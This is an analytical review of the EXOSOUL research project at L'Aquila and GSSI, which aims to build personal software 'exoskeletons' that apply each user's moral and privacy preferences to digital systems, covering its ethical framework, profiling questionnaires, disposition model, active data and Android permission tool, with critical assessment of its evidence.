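# EXOSOUL: Paola Inverardi's project to make autonomous systems respect each user's moral preferences

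## What EXOSOUL set out to build, and who is behind it

EXOSOUL is an Italian research project in software engineering and ethics. Its researchers want to build personal software, which they call an exoskeleton, that stands between a person and digital systems and makes their interactions fit her moral and privacy preferences. If a website, an app or a self-driving car is about to do something for her that she would consider wrong, the exoskeleton should block or change the action. The computer scientist Paola Inverardi leads the project, which is based at the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute (GSSI), a doctoral school in the same city.

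Inverardi is a software engineering researcher. According to her online CV, *Prof. Paola Inverardi*, she began her career at an Olivetti research centre in Pisa in 1981 and held a chair of computer science at L'Aquila from 1994 to 2022. She was rector of that university from 2013 to 2019 and has been rector of GSSI since September 2022. A short biography from the German digital research institute bidt, also titled *Prof. Paola Inverardi*, lists her main subjects as software architectures, mobile applications, and adaptive and autonomous systems. That background shaped the project, since Inverardi treats a moral problem largely as a problem of deciding which component makes which decisions and through which interface a person can overrule them.

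### The problem as Inverardi states it

In her essay *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, Inverardi uses a queue to illustrate the problem. A system serves people strictly in order of arrival, which its designer considers fair. A woman in the queue would like to give her place to an older woman behind her, but she can't, because nobody designed the system to let two people swap. No law forbids the swap, so the software has taken away a choice that the law left to her. Inverardi thinks digital systems have for years made procedures more rigid than the rules behind them, and she quotes the answer people get when they complain: "yes this could be possible, but the system does not allow it".

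Autonomous systems, which make decisions without asking a person each time, make this worse because they make more of the decisions. Inverardi judges them by the standard of human dignity, in the sense proposed in 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body of the European Commission. In this sense, dignity means that people deserve respect in their dealings with such technologies. Inverardi concludes that people must be able to control information about themselves and the decisions that systems make on their behalf.

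Europe already regulates some of this, above all through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. In the abstract of her 2020 talk *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect Ethics and Privacy of Users*, Inverardi credits the GDPR with having "effectively enhanced the protection of users". In the essay, she is more skeptical and calls it debatable whether such laws protect dignity. She argues that legislation follows problems rather than preventing them, and that a legal right can be reduced to very little when it is implemented on screen. For example, the GDPR obliges websites to let visitors say whether they consent to profiling cookies, but the consent dialogues are so long and complicated, even for an expert, that the choice often comes down to accepting or not accepting.

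Codes of ethics and transparency rules have a different weakness. They tell developers how to behave but give users nothing to do. On the project's website, Exosoul, the team calls this a paradox because everyone recognises human beings as the central actors, yet they remain "passive consumers" while the companies that produce the systems keep the power and the burden of protecting their rights. Alfieri (2025) repeats the argument after the European Union's AI Act of 2024, in *Ethics and Privacy in the Age of AI*, a doctoral thesis that Inverardi tutored.

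All of this rests on examples, not on measurements of how often systems override choices of this kind. A better queue system could solve the queue problem without an exoskeleton, and Inverardi herself says that a digital system could easily manage the exchange if its designers had provided for it. To justify software on the user's side, she needs another premise, which she poses as a question: the producer can guarantee that a system obeys the law, but who takes care of the values of each person? No designer can write every customer's morals into every product in advance, so for those morals to count, customers need to bring them to each product through software of their own.

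### Hard ethics and soft ethics

That still leaves open which decisions belong to the user and which to the system. To answer this, the project borrows a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. His *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) defines hard ethics as moral reasoning that helps to make, shape or change the law. Hard ethics can therefore oppose existing law, so "one ought to do it" does not imply "one may do it". His example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger although the law required it. Soft ethics covers the same moral ground but starts once the law has been followed. It concerns what people ought to do "over and above the existing regulation", without breaking the law, bypassing it or trying to change it, so "ought" does imply "may". Floridi draws the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid with an open top, with technical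 feasibility as the base and legal compliance and human rights as the two sides.

EXOSOUL's researchers use the terms more simply. For them, hard ethics means the laws and accepted norms that every system must follow, and soft ethics means the moral choices left open to a person once she has obeyed those laws and norms. These definitions don't cover cases like Rosa Parks's. In the slides for a talk in Pisa, Inverardi (2021) assigned hard ethics to systems and soft ethics to individuals, and wrote that digital legislation defines and enforces hard ethics.

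The team has also broadened soft ethics. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) extend it to include the freedom to choose among permitted actions according to one's own priorities, whether or not the choice is admirable. This is probably the bigger departure from Floridi. His soft ethics is about what one ought to do, while theirs is largely about what a particular person tends to do. A questionnaire can show how someone tends to act, but not how they ought to act.

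Donati and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a website that sells train tickets. The operator has to make the site comply with the GDPR for every customer, which is hard ethics. Whether to add a contribution towards decarbonisation is soft ethics, and the customer's own digital assistant can make that choice for her. Most of their cases involve similarly small choices, such as whether an assistant should switch off the ad blocker on an independent newspaper's site, lower the thermostat to save energy, or suggest the ethically sourced product over the cheaper one. If a user expresses no preference, Inverardi expects the system to fall back on the law and on its maker's default, such as first come, first served.

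In one of their examples, a care robot must guarantee the safety of its patients (hard ethics) and should also refrain from forcing a pill on a patient if this would injure her dignity (soft ethics). But missing a pill can also endanger her safety, so somebody has to decide whether the pill is a matter of hard or soft ethics before her preference can count. The distinction doesn't help with that decision. Floridi warned that the two kinds of ethics are often inextricably intertwined in practice.

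### The 2019 framework and the team

The research programme dates from 2019, when Autili, Di Ruscio, Inverardi, Patrizio Pelliccione and Massimo Tivoli presented EXOSOUL in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*, published in the journal *IEEE Access*. Their ambition was to generate the exoskeleton automatically from any user's preferences, since writing a filter by hand for one person with known opinions is ordinary programming. They named three challenges that, in their view, nobody had yet addressed.

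The first is to define the range of moral preferences that an exoskeleton should handle and to infer where a given user stands within it. Asking the user to pick a moral theory would not work because, as the team notes on the Exosoul site, people move between rules, consequences and virtues as the situation changes and rarely apply any of these alone. The inferred preferences must also be compatible with the law, and exoskeletons with different preferences must be able to interact without deadlock, such as two cars each waiting for the other to go first.

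The second challenge concerns privacy, which the team treats as one part of ethics. The team proposes using active data, which is personal data packaged with code that controls its use, sharing and deletion according to its owner's preferences. This would apply mainly to data exchanged between people and their mobile apps. The third challenge is to generate ethical actuators for systems that act with some autonomy, such as cars. An ethical actuator sits between the part of a system that makes decisions and the parts that carry them out, and blocks actions that the user's preferences rule out.

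The framework does not specify the exoskeleton's physical form. The team's suggestions range from software libraries that a person installs on her devices to an interface she might "wear", eventually on a chip in her body. The team's 2019 paper is a plan, in which they discuss the challenges in terms of feasibility and risks.

Two of the three challenges are jobs for software engineers, but the other, finding out what a person's morals are, is not, so the team brought in people from other fields. By November 2021 Inverardi listed six computer scientists: herself, her four co-authors and Gianluca Scoccia. She also listed the philosophers Simone Gozzano, Marco Segala, Lorenzo Greco and Donatella Donati, the sociologist Geraldina Roberti, the psychologist Massimiliano Palmiero, and Patrizio Migliarini. One post was still open, and law was among the disciplines she named.

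The group was still active in 2025. According to the meeting list on the Exosoul site, Inverardi presented the project on 30 September. Other sessions that autumn covered age-verification systems, the ethical reasoning of large language models, and a reference architecture for what the group calls ethical-aware autonomous systems.

The University of L'Aquila funds EXOSOUL, according to the project's website, and Inverardi credited the university in her 2020 talk. Later work also received national funding. Donati and colleagues acknowledge the Italian Ministry of University and Research, which supports GSSI as a "Department of Excellence" for 2023–2027, and HALO, a project on ethical-aware adjustable autonomous systems within PRIN, a national research grant programme.

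### From a questionnaire to a decision

*Exosoul*, published by Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues in 2022, gives the most concrete account of how the parts would work together on an ordinary day. Its scheme has three work packages and follows a user from her first contact with the software to a finished decision.

A new user fills in a questionnaire, and the software uses her answers to assign her one of a small number of default ethical profiles. An ethical profile is a machine-readable record of a user's moral preferences. The researchers prepare the defaults in advance, drawing on a survey of earlier attempts to profile people from an ethical perspective. A proxy, a program that stands between the user and the sites and apps she requests, then checks each site or app for ethical questions. When it finds one, it condenses the question and passes it to an inference engine, which works out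 an answer from her profile. The proxy uses the answer to fill in a form or acts on it in some other way, and the user confirms the choice. She can also correct the software through a customisation and feedback interface, and the default profile gradually becomes her own. Alfieri and colleagues call the approach hybrid because it starts from general types of people and then refines them with personal data.

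In the ticket site example, the proxy detects the box for the decarbonisation contribution and uses the engine to work out whether this customer would pay. It then ticks the box or leaves it empty, and shows her the result before she buys.

The paper deals only with the default profiles, and some of the remaining steps look harder. The proxy has to recognise ethical questions, which is easy when a box is marked "decarbonisation". It has nothing to find in Inverardi's queue example, because the problem there is an option that the designer left out. Asking the user to confirm the proxy's inferences protects her from wrong ones, but each confirmation takes a moment's attention, and the time that cookie dialogues take was part of Inverardi's original complaint. The exoskeleton saves effort only if checking a proposed answer is much quicker than thinking of one, and in a moving car there may be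 no time for either.

### What the makers of systems would have to accept

The missing swap button reflects a limit that the team acknowledges. On the Exosoul site, it writes that its approach "cannot be independent from the software the citizens are interacting with". In a car, an ethical actuator has to sit between the part that decides and the part that brakes or steers, so the manufacturer has to leave room for it there. Inverardi's 2021 slides list the interfaces and protocols that systems must offer among the project's open challenges. The dependence varies from case to case. A proxy that ticks boxes on a website can use the boxes that already exist, but it can give up its user's place in a queue only if the queue system supports swaps.

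The team presents this as a strength. It considers the list of requirements for producers no less important a result than the exoskeleton, and it expects users to deal only with the part of the digital world that accepts those requirements. That would put pressure on producers and open a market, much as open-source software did. Producers would also benefit, the team argues, because when a system acts on the ethics its user specified, responsibility for the action moves from the maker to the user.

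Neither incentive is very convincing. People can easily refuse to deal with a system when there is a rival next door, but refusing is much harder when the system belongs to the only railway in the region. The pressure grows with the number of people who use exoskeletons, and few will want one before many systems accept it. Cookie dialogues are also a discouraging precedent. The law obliged companies to offer a choice, and by Inverardi's own account they offered it in a form that wears people out. Companies would have even more freedom if the interface were voluntary.

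Shifting liability to the user might well attract manufacturers, but software meant to protect her from powerful companies would then also relieve those companies of blame. She could be held responsible for a decision that a program derived from her questionnaire in a situation she never imagined.

### Users with unattractive values

If the makers cooperate, an exoskeleton that serves every user will also serve selfish and prejudiced people, and people whose values are opposed to one another. The worry is plausible. In a 2022 survey of 317 people recruited at the University of L'Aquila, Alfieri and colleagues labelled about a third of respondents "opportunist".

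Donati and colleagues accept the point and call it "a burden that we have to accept". They compare the exoskeleton to a free press, which people value independently of what any newspaper prints. Their second defence is that the law limits the exoskeleton. It operates only within soft ethics, so stricter laws leave it less room. They expect systems to contain fixed constraints that stop a user's preference from taking effect where it would be unlawful. Recording a preference is also not the same as endorsing it, and they say their aim is to correct an imbalance of power that leaves users without a voice.

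This deals reasonably well with preferences that are against the law, but does much less about those that are lawful and ugly. A user might gladly give up her place in the queue, except to people of a certain appearance. She can already do this, so the software grants her no new permission, but it would carry out her preference every time, without her having to look at the person she passes over. The comparison with the press is weak here, because readers can see what a newspaper prints and argue with it, while the man who stays at the back of the queue may never learn that anyone made a choice about him.

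The appeal to the law also works only where the law is decent, as Donati and colleagues acknowledge. Floridi considers it a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments and companies disregard human rights, and names China, North Korea and Russia. The defence is stronger within the European Union, but it has a practical weakness there too. Donati and colleagues expect the autonomous system that delivers a service to implement hard ethics, so protecting other people from a user's exoskeleton would fall largely to the same producers whose power the exoskeleton was meant to reduce.

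## How the project tries to learn a person's moral preferences

An exoskeleton needs an ethical profile of its user before it can act for her. Between 2022 and 2026 the team tried three ways of producing one. It first sorted people into types by personality. It then asked them what they would do in everyday situations and why. Most recently, it built a formal model meant to extend those answers to situations the questions hadn't covered.

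### Sorting people into types

In their 2022 survey of L'Aquila students, Alfieri and colleagues looked for the default profiles that a new user would start from. Their 15-minute online questionnaire measured seven traits. Two came from Ethics Position Theory, a psychological account of how people judge right and wrong: idealism (holding to absolute principles and avoiding harm to others) and relativism (judging by the situation and its consequences). Four were personality traits: honesty/humility, conscientiousness, narcissism and Machiavellianism (roughly, a readiness to manipulate people). The last was normativism, a worldview that puts external norms such as law and order first. Respondents also answered ten questions about how often they did certain things online, such as using a friend's photo without permission, running unlicensed software or reading a site's privacy policy before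 registering.

After dropping 13 of the 330 respondents as statistical outliers, the researchers ran a cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores, and settled on two groups. The 210 students in the larger group scored higher on idealism, honesty/humility and conscientiousness, and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The researchers called them "virtuous" and the other 107 "opportunist". The silhouette value, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the other, was 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers consider that acceptable, but it is low enough that the two groups can't be sharply separated.

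The profile needs to predict behaviour, and the groups did differ in how they behaved. The researchers tested this with an F statistic, which grows as the groups move apart relative to the spread within them. F was 26.09 for privacy violations, 29.89 for copyright infringements and 6.37 for caution, all statistically significant. For 317 people in two groups, F/(F + 315) converts each value into the share of the variance that group membership accounts for. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives about 8%, 9% and 2%. Software that has only the label "opportunist" for a user can therefore predict very little about what she does online.

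Even these shares may be too high, because the students reported their own behaviour. A student who admits that she tends to manipulate others may also be more willing to admit that she copies software, so some of the link between personality and behaviour could come from differences in candour.

The paper also reports that a statistical procedure assigned 98.7% of the students to the same group as the cluster analysis had, and 98.1% under cross-validation. The procedure used the same seven traits that had defined the groups, so close agreement was to be expected. The figures don't measure whether a virtuous student is less likely to copy software.

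The researchers also tried four groups, to match the four moral types in Ethics Position Theory, and named them legalist, sensible, virtuous and opportunist. The silhouette fell to 0.20. Opportunists differed from the other three groups in privacy violations, but those three did not differ from one another. The same kind of calculation gives shares of about 7% for privacy violations, 8% for copyright infringements and 3 to 4% for caution, so doubling the number of types added almost nothing. The researchers called this version a work in progress.

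### Asking what people would do, and why

In 2022 the team considered its findings "very promising". A year later, Alfieri and four of the project's philosophers abandoned the method. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023), they cited its "poor predictive powers" and concluded that a label such as idealistic or Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient to determine what someone would do in specific circumstances. They also disliked the labels. Classing a third of people as "opportunist" is probably the wrong start for a project that promises to respect people's preferences, whatever they are.

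Their new questionnaire has thirteen short scenarios. In one of them, the respondent is about to leave a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. A messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing out numbered cards by hand. Would she stop and help? She answers yes or no, and then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four reasons weighed on her choice:

- the consequences for others
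- the consequences for herself
- her personal experiences
- respect for the law

The first two reasons represent moral theories that judge an act by its consequences, and the other two represent theories that judge it by personal or public rules. The designers wrote some scenarios to test a particular reason. The post office scenario is about consequences for others, Wikipedia's request for a donation is about consequences for oneself, and an unguarded private garden full of ripe fruit is about the law.

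The team had fairly good reasons for not using an existing psychological questionnaire on general values. Some of these questionnaires are based on moral foundations theory and ask how much people care about fairness, loyalty, authority and so on. Others treat morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and ask about areas of life such as family or property. Alfieri and colleagues objected that a preference expressed about family may not carry over to anything else, and that people can act rightly or wrongly when nobody else is involved. Donati and colleagues criticized Shalom Schwartz's widely used list of basic values, which includes benevolence and conformity, because many of its terms already sound like praise and so suggest how one ought to act. A practical difficulty is that a high score for benevolence doesn't much help a program decide whether to tick a donation box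 unless the program also has information about what benevolence leads this user to do.

The Moral Machine is closer to what the team wanted. Researchers at MIT asked people to choose between two actions of a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. Like the L'Aquila questionnaire, the experiment collects choices, but researchers have to deduce the reasons behind them, while the EXOSOUL team asks for the reasons directly. The Moral Machine's designers were looking for principles that society at large would accept in its cars, whereas the EXOSOUL team wants to know what one person prefers. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap that Inverardi co-wrote, cites the Moral Machine results as confirmation that ethical preferences are subjective, because they vary with demographic and cultural traits. This only partly supports the project, because if preferences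 differed mainly between cultures, a manufacturer could ship different defaults to different countries and nobody would need a personal profile.

### What the pilot showed

The team tried the questionnaire on 122 people to check whether the scenarios tested the reasons they were meant to test. The 88 who finished took 26 minutes on average. The team concluded that the scenarios "worked as anticipated".

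Its table doesn't quite support this. One scenario asks whether the respondent would tell an acquaintance about a lie that is damaging the acquaintance's reputation. Fourteen people said no, and the researchers wrote that these people justified their answer mainly by the consequences for themselves, which scored 4.36 on average. But personal experience scored 4.43. With only fourteen people, that gap means nothing, so the table gives no reason to single out self-interest. The fruit garden scenario has the same problem. Among the 76 people who would not steal the fruit, respect for the law averaged 4.04 and personal experience 4.01.

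Personal experience scored above 4 for every scenario and answer the researchers reported. They accept that this makes it uninformative and propose replacing it with two new reasons: the satisfaction a person gets from her choice and how the choice makes her look to others.

Another weakness is that most respondents gave the same answers. Of the 88, 83 would not hack their exam grades, 76 would leave the fruit and 74 would report the lie. Only 10 would give to Wikipedia. Questions like these do little to distinguish one user from another, which is the purpose of a personal profile. The questions about hacking exam grades and "stealing" fruit arguably don't belong to soft ethics, because the law has already settled them. Five of the seven scenarios that appear in the paper also take place offline, although the exoskeleton is supposed to act in the digital world.

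The pilot also did not compare respondents' answers with their actual behaviour, even though the team had dropped personality types because they predicted behaviour badly. It is therefore not yet known whether the second method predicts behaviour better than the first. The researchers wrote in 2023 that a larger survey, comparable in size to the 2022 one, was already under way, but the team's 2024 and 2026 papers on the questionnaire contain no results from it.

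### From answers to dispositions

Even a perfect questionnaire would cover only thirteen situations, and the exoskeleton will spend nearly all its time in others. The team therefore turned to the philosophical idea of a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a helpful person would help if she met someone in need. Dispositions fit everyday morality better than a fixed type does, because they come in degrees and circumstances can block them, as when a kind person snaps at a colleague after a terrible week.

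*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a rough first version, which classifies scenarios by which of the four reasons they put pressure on. Each reason is either under pressure or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 categories, and a preference learned from one scenario applies to every other scenario in its category. Someone who takes the fruit and gives the law a low rating is classified as "law defying" wherever the law is the reason under pressure. The scheme can't distinguish taking the fruit from cheating on taxes, though many people who would do the first would never do the second.

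Before recording a disposition, the software was also supposed to check that a person's answer was consistent with her reasons. Someone who helps the clerk passes if she rates the consequences for others at 4 but fails if she rates them at 1, in which case the software learns nothing from her answer. The researchers called this check an oracle because they assumed it existed and had not built it. Building it would have required software that could work out from a scenario's text whether "yes" is the good answer, as in the post office scenario, or the bad one, as in the garden scenario.

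A deeper problem with the check is that the question asks how much a reason weighed, and a person can give a reason great weight and still act against it. In the researchers' example, the check counts a person as inconsistent if she takes the fruit and says that respect for the law weighed heavily on her choice. But she may have thought hard about the law and then decided that taking one pear would do no harm.

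### The fruit garden, worked through

In the 2026 model, Donati and colleagues replaced the oracle with a calculation. The designer of a scenario now has to supply two things that the respondent never sees. One is the world setting, a list of features that are true or false. For the garden these include "private property", "no one observing" and "presence of desirable object". The other is a rating of each possible action on the four reasons, with respect for the law now widened to compliance with social norms. The paper's example uses these numbers:

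| Reason | Designer's rating for taking the fruit | Designer's rating for leaving it | User's own rating after choosing to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Consequences for oneself | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Social norms | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Personal experience | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Written as vectors, taking the fruit is (1,4,1,3), leaving it is (5,2,5,4), and the user's justification is (1,5,1,5). To see whether her reasons fit her action, the software compares her vector with the designer's vector for the same action. It adds up the smaller number in each row, adds up the larger number in each row, and divides the first sum by the second:

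(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75

A score of 1 would mean that the vectors are identical. The threshold in the example is 0.7, so her answer counts as consistent, and the software records a disposition to choose (1,4,1,3) over (5,2,5,4) in this setting.

The software uses the user's own ratings only to decide whether her answer counts, then discards them and records the designer's. Suppose another user takes the fruit although social norms weighed heavily with her, and rates her reasons (1,4,4,3). She also scores 9/12, so she passes, and the software records the same disregard for norms for her as for anyone else who takes the fruit and passes. A third user leaves the fruit alone only because she fears getting into trouble, and answers (1,5,1,3). Against the designer's (5,2,5,4) she scores 7/19, or about 0.37, and the software records nothing. The method therefore works best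 for people whose motives the designer expected, which conflicts with the project's focus on individual morality. Donati and colleagues say they treat the designer's ratings as objective for simplicity, and that in practice people could use their own. That would help, but someone would have to collect those ratings from each user.

### Situations the user was never asked about

Once the software has a set of dispositions, it handles a new choice by looking for a recorded case with exactly the same setting and available actions. If it finds one, it repeats the recorded choice. Exact matches will be rare, and the paper lists several options for other cases without committing to any. The software could do nothing, pick at random, or reuse a choice that the user made from a longer or shorter list of actions. It could also use the closest recorded case, found either by counting how many true-or-false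 features differ or by comparing the ratings of the available actions.

Donati and colleagues illustrate this with a digital assistant holding its user's place in an electronic queue where a person in a wheelchair is also waiting. They rate swapping places at (4,4,4,5) and doing nothing at (4,4,2,2). The assistant finds an earlier case with a similar setting and similar actions, and swaps places.

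The example doesn't give the numbers for that earlier case, so it doesn't test how well the matching works. The numbers it does give are worrying, because the similarity between swapping and not swapping is 12/17, or about 0.71, just above the threshold in the fruit example. By that standard, a user could refuse to swap, give exactly the reasons the designer had assigned to swapping, and still count as consistent. Four ratings are probably too few to separate obviously opposite actions, and the authors concede that this set of reasons may be too coarse.

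Much therefore depends on the settings. Suppose the software had only one record of its user, that she took the fruit, and chose the action with the most similar ratings. Taking the fruit is closer to doing nothing (8/13, or 0.62) than to swapping (9/17, or 0.53), so the software would leave the person in the wheelchair waiting. A sensible system would reject the comparison because a garden and a queue are very different settings. But the software can compare only the features that somebody has listed, and a plain count gives each of them equal weight. The paper notes that fruit rotting on the ground might turn a "no" into a "yes". If nobody has listed that feature, the software can't distinguish a garden with rotting fruit from one without.

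The researchers also note that reusing a choice from a longer list can be misleading. A person may take the apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but take the peach when there is no pear. They plan to have software learn the matching rules from each user's recorded dispositions, using inductive logic programming. The current questionnaire would provide at most thirteen examples per person. The 2026 paper reports no data, so all of this remains a design.

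### Do people act consistently?

The whole model depends on the premise that people act in similar ways in similar situations. Donati and colleagues admit that this may be false but adopt it "lacking evidence to the contrary". They presume that when a helpful person acts selfishly, something interfered with her disposition. The Exosoul site expresses less confidence in this premise and describes everyday morality as "in constant flux".

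Studies that asked people the same moral question repeatedly provide some evidence to the contrary. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 people, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and shuffled the layout to make repeated pairs hard to recognise. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals were also very consistent, giving their usual answer about 99% of the time in the second study. On pairs that divided people, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time.

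In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to the same question changed 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The more time had passed between two sessions, the more the two models differed. The error rate in predicting answers was 5 to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

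The premise may still hold despite these results, because people gave their usual answer most of the time, and choosing who gets a kidney is much harder than deciding whether to help a clerk. But the studies repeated identical questions, while EXOSOUL requires people to be consistent across questions that are only similar, which is more demanding. Even in the trolley problem, where a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues found in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* that details of the situation affect people's judgements. If a user's answers to the EXOSOUL scenarios changed as often as those about kidneys, one to three of her thirteen answers would differ from her usual ones on any given day.

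The pattern in the kidney studies is more troubling for the project than the averages, because people were least consistent on the questions that divide them, which are the ones a personal profile is for. They were most consistent where almost everyone agreed, and there a common default would work just as well.

The team expects to correct profiles through user feedback, which would catch some errors. But Keswani and colleagues point out a problem for anyone who trains software on moral preferences, which is how to interpret a changed answer. If a person answers differently in June than she did in May, she may have reconsidered, and the software should follow her new answer. But it shouldn't if she was just tired. The 2026 model can't distinguish these cases because it attributes every departure from a disposition to interference.

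## Protecting personal data: active data, app permissions and privacy profiles

The EXOSOUL team treats privacy as one part of a person's ethics. In slides for a talk in Urbino, Inverardi (2021) illustrates this with two self-driving rental cars heading for the same parking space. By default the closer car takes it. But the passenger in the farther car has health problems, and if she reveals this, the other passenger may give up the space. Whether to reveal her health problems is a privacy decision, but she makes it by weighing the consequences and guessing how kind the other passenger will be.

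If privacy preferences come from a person's morals, software could learn them once, from general questions, and apply them in every app. Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, argue that a privacy profile should rest on ethical considerations rather than a person's habits in one domain. This is debatable, because what people reveal depends heavily on who is asking. A patient tells her doctor things she would never tell her employer, though her morals are the same in both conversations. Disclosure also depends on context in Inverardi's own example, where the passenger's car would share her health status only while it is in the car park.

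### Data that carry their own rules

When a user gives an online shop her phone number, the shop's programs control who sees it and for how long. Active data would move that control into the data itself. Inverardi's design packages the personal data with the owner's privacy rules, a record of where the data are in their life cycle, and a component that monitors requests and enforces the rules. Other programs could reach the data only through the package's interfaces.

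Software would generate the rules from the owner's preferences, so she wouldn't have to program them herself. Inverardi suggests using specification patterns, which are templates for common kinds of rule. Each has a version in structured English and one in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The car park rule, for example, allows "weak-health-status" to be shared only between the events "entering-parking-lot" and "exiting-parking-lot". A program that can detect these two events can enforce the rule without any medical knowledge.

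The package could also delete its contents. The team calls this apoptosis, after the process by which a cell destroys itself in response to a certain signal, and sees it as the basic way to provide the right to be forgotten. A timer could trigger the deletion, but the team says on the Exosoul site that it should also depend on what others do with the data. For example, if a customer gave a shop a phone number for a delivery, the package might delete the number when the shop tried to pass it to an advertiser.

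The four-page paper *Hey, my data are mine!* (Scoccia, Autili and colleagues, 2020), written for a conference track on new ideas, presented active data with a demonstration in the mobile domain. The obvious difficulty is that the data can be copied. A delivery driver has to be able to read the phone number, and once it is on a screen he can write it down. A program that receives the digits can likewise save them in an ordinary file with no rules attached, and that copy would remain after the package was deleted.

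Encryption doesn't remove this difficulty. Vanish, a 2009 system that the team cites in *Hey, my data are mine!*, encrypted a message and scattered pieces of the key across a peer-to-peer network, which discarded them after some hours. Nobody could decrypt the message after that, but a recipient who had already opened it could keep the text. Deletion triggered by misuse is harder still, because the package has to detect the misuse and can't monitor a copy in someone else's database.

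One remedy is for receivers to run only software that keeps the data inside the package, which again depends on the makers of systems. Another is for the package to answer queries without releasing the data. A cinema, for example, can check whether a customer is over 18 without seeing her date of birth. It could still store the answer, but it would learn less. Active data would therefore probably help most with honest companies that lose track of the data they hold, and least with companies determined to keep it.

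### Giving an app less to begin with

The team's most developed privacy software works by withholding data, which is easier than getting them back. *Enhancing Trustability of Android Applications via User-Centric Flexible Permissions* (Scoccia, Malavolta and colleagues, 2021) describes this software, Android Flexible Permissions (AFP), which gives users finer control over what their apps can access.

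Up to version 5.1.1, Android made people accept all of an app's permissions before installing it or go without the app. From version 6, released in 2015, an app asked for a permission when it first needed it, but the user's answer still applied to the whole app. Android also grouped related permissions, so an app that a user had allowed to read her contacts could get permission to change them without asking her again.

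AFP lets users set permissions separately for each feature of an app, and choose a level of access as well as simply allowing or denying it. For example, a user could share her exact location with Facebook's events feature so that it can find events nearby, but share only her city with the feature that publishes her posts.

To make this possible, the developer uploads the finished app to a server and marks which parts of the code belong to which feature. The server then rewrites the app so that each call to a sensitive function, such as the one that reads the phone's location, goes to AFP's library. The user sets her preferences when she first opens the app. If she lets a feature access only her city and it requests her location, the library returns the city's geographical centre. The app receives a valid location and usually keeps working, whereas a refusal might crash it.

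The researchers ran four experiments. In one, they put 1,277 free apps through the rewriting software, which took 41 seconds per app on average and 143 at most. They did not test whether these apps still worked after rewriting. They also compared seven apps before and after rewriting and found no significant difference in processor load or memory use. The software could not convert one app chosen for a later experiment because the app used reflection, which lets a program choose which function to call while it is running. AFP inspects the code beforehand and can miss such calls, so a developer could use reflection to get around it.

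In the user study, 47 people tried three apps with both AFP and Android's own permissions. About half started with AFP and the rest with Android's permissions. Their median rating of the way the apps asked for permission was "trustable" with AFP and "neutral" with Android. AFP scored 78 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. A researcher had explained AFP to the participants beforehand and stayed with them during the trial, which may have made their answers more favorable.

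The participants' choices are probably better evidence than their ratings. Two features of an online marketplace app used the phone's location, and 85% of participants limited the first feature to their city or region, while 81% did so for the second. People clearly wanted an option between allowing and refusing access. But the spread of choices was almost the same for both features, so there is little sign that they needed a separate setting for each. The participants also rated the levels as more useful than the division by feature. Android later moved towards levels too, and since version 12, released in 2021, users have been able to give an app an approximate location.

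Developers were less enthusiastic. Eleven marked the features of twelve apps, which took a median of 136 seconds and half an hour in the slowest case. Six said they would use AFP. They gave it a usability score of just under 50, which Scoccia and colleagues interpret as "OK", although the average for this questionnaire is usually put at about 68. The developers were also volunteers, and a company that earns money from users' locations would have much less reason to cooperate.

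### Who fills in the settings?

Finer control requires users to make more decisions. Participants took about 22 seconds per app on average to configure AFP, so someone with 80 apps would need about half an hour. The team therefore wanted software to choose the settings.

In *A self-configuring and adaptive privacy-aware permission system for Android apps*, Scoccia and Inverardi (2020) extended AFP to configure permissions based on a user's known privacy preferences and to change those permissions later if new threats appear. They evaluated the new system's speed and accuracy on data from 46 Android users.

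In the same year Migliarini and three colleagues proposed a Personal Preferences Automation Module for phones. It would infer, apply and enforce a user's choices, from tedious routine settings to sensitive ethical decisions. They illustrated this vision of future software with two scenarios. They also warned that preference settings can themselves compromise a person's privacy or help others profile her. The warning applies to their own module, because a complete list of what a user wants to keep private would help anyone looking for that information.

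### What the fitness data showed

Neither proposal settled which questions the software should ask. Di Ruscio and colleagues looked for an answer in an existing dataset on the privacy preferences of people who had filled in a questionnaire and used a simulated fitness app. The dataset contained 444 items: 202 about fitness, 113 about the app and 129 generic.

The participants had already described themselves as privacy conservatives, unconcerned, fence-sitters or advanced users. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these labels from their other answers, and it did little better than guessing. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed below 0.65 for every label. The researchers concluded that people's descriptions of themselves don't reflect their "real privacy category", and that administrators should do the profiling instead.

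That is an odd conclusion for a project meant to give people a voice. A simpler explanation is that two people with identical settings could reasonably choose different labels, because "advanced user" describes a skill and "unconcerned" describes an attitude.

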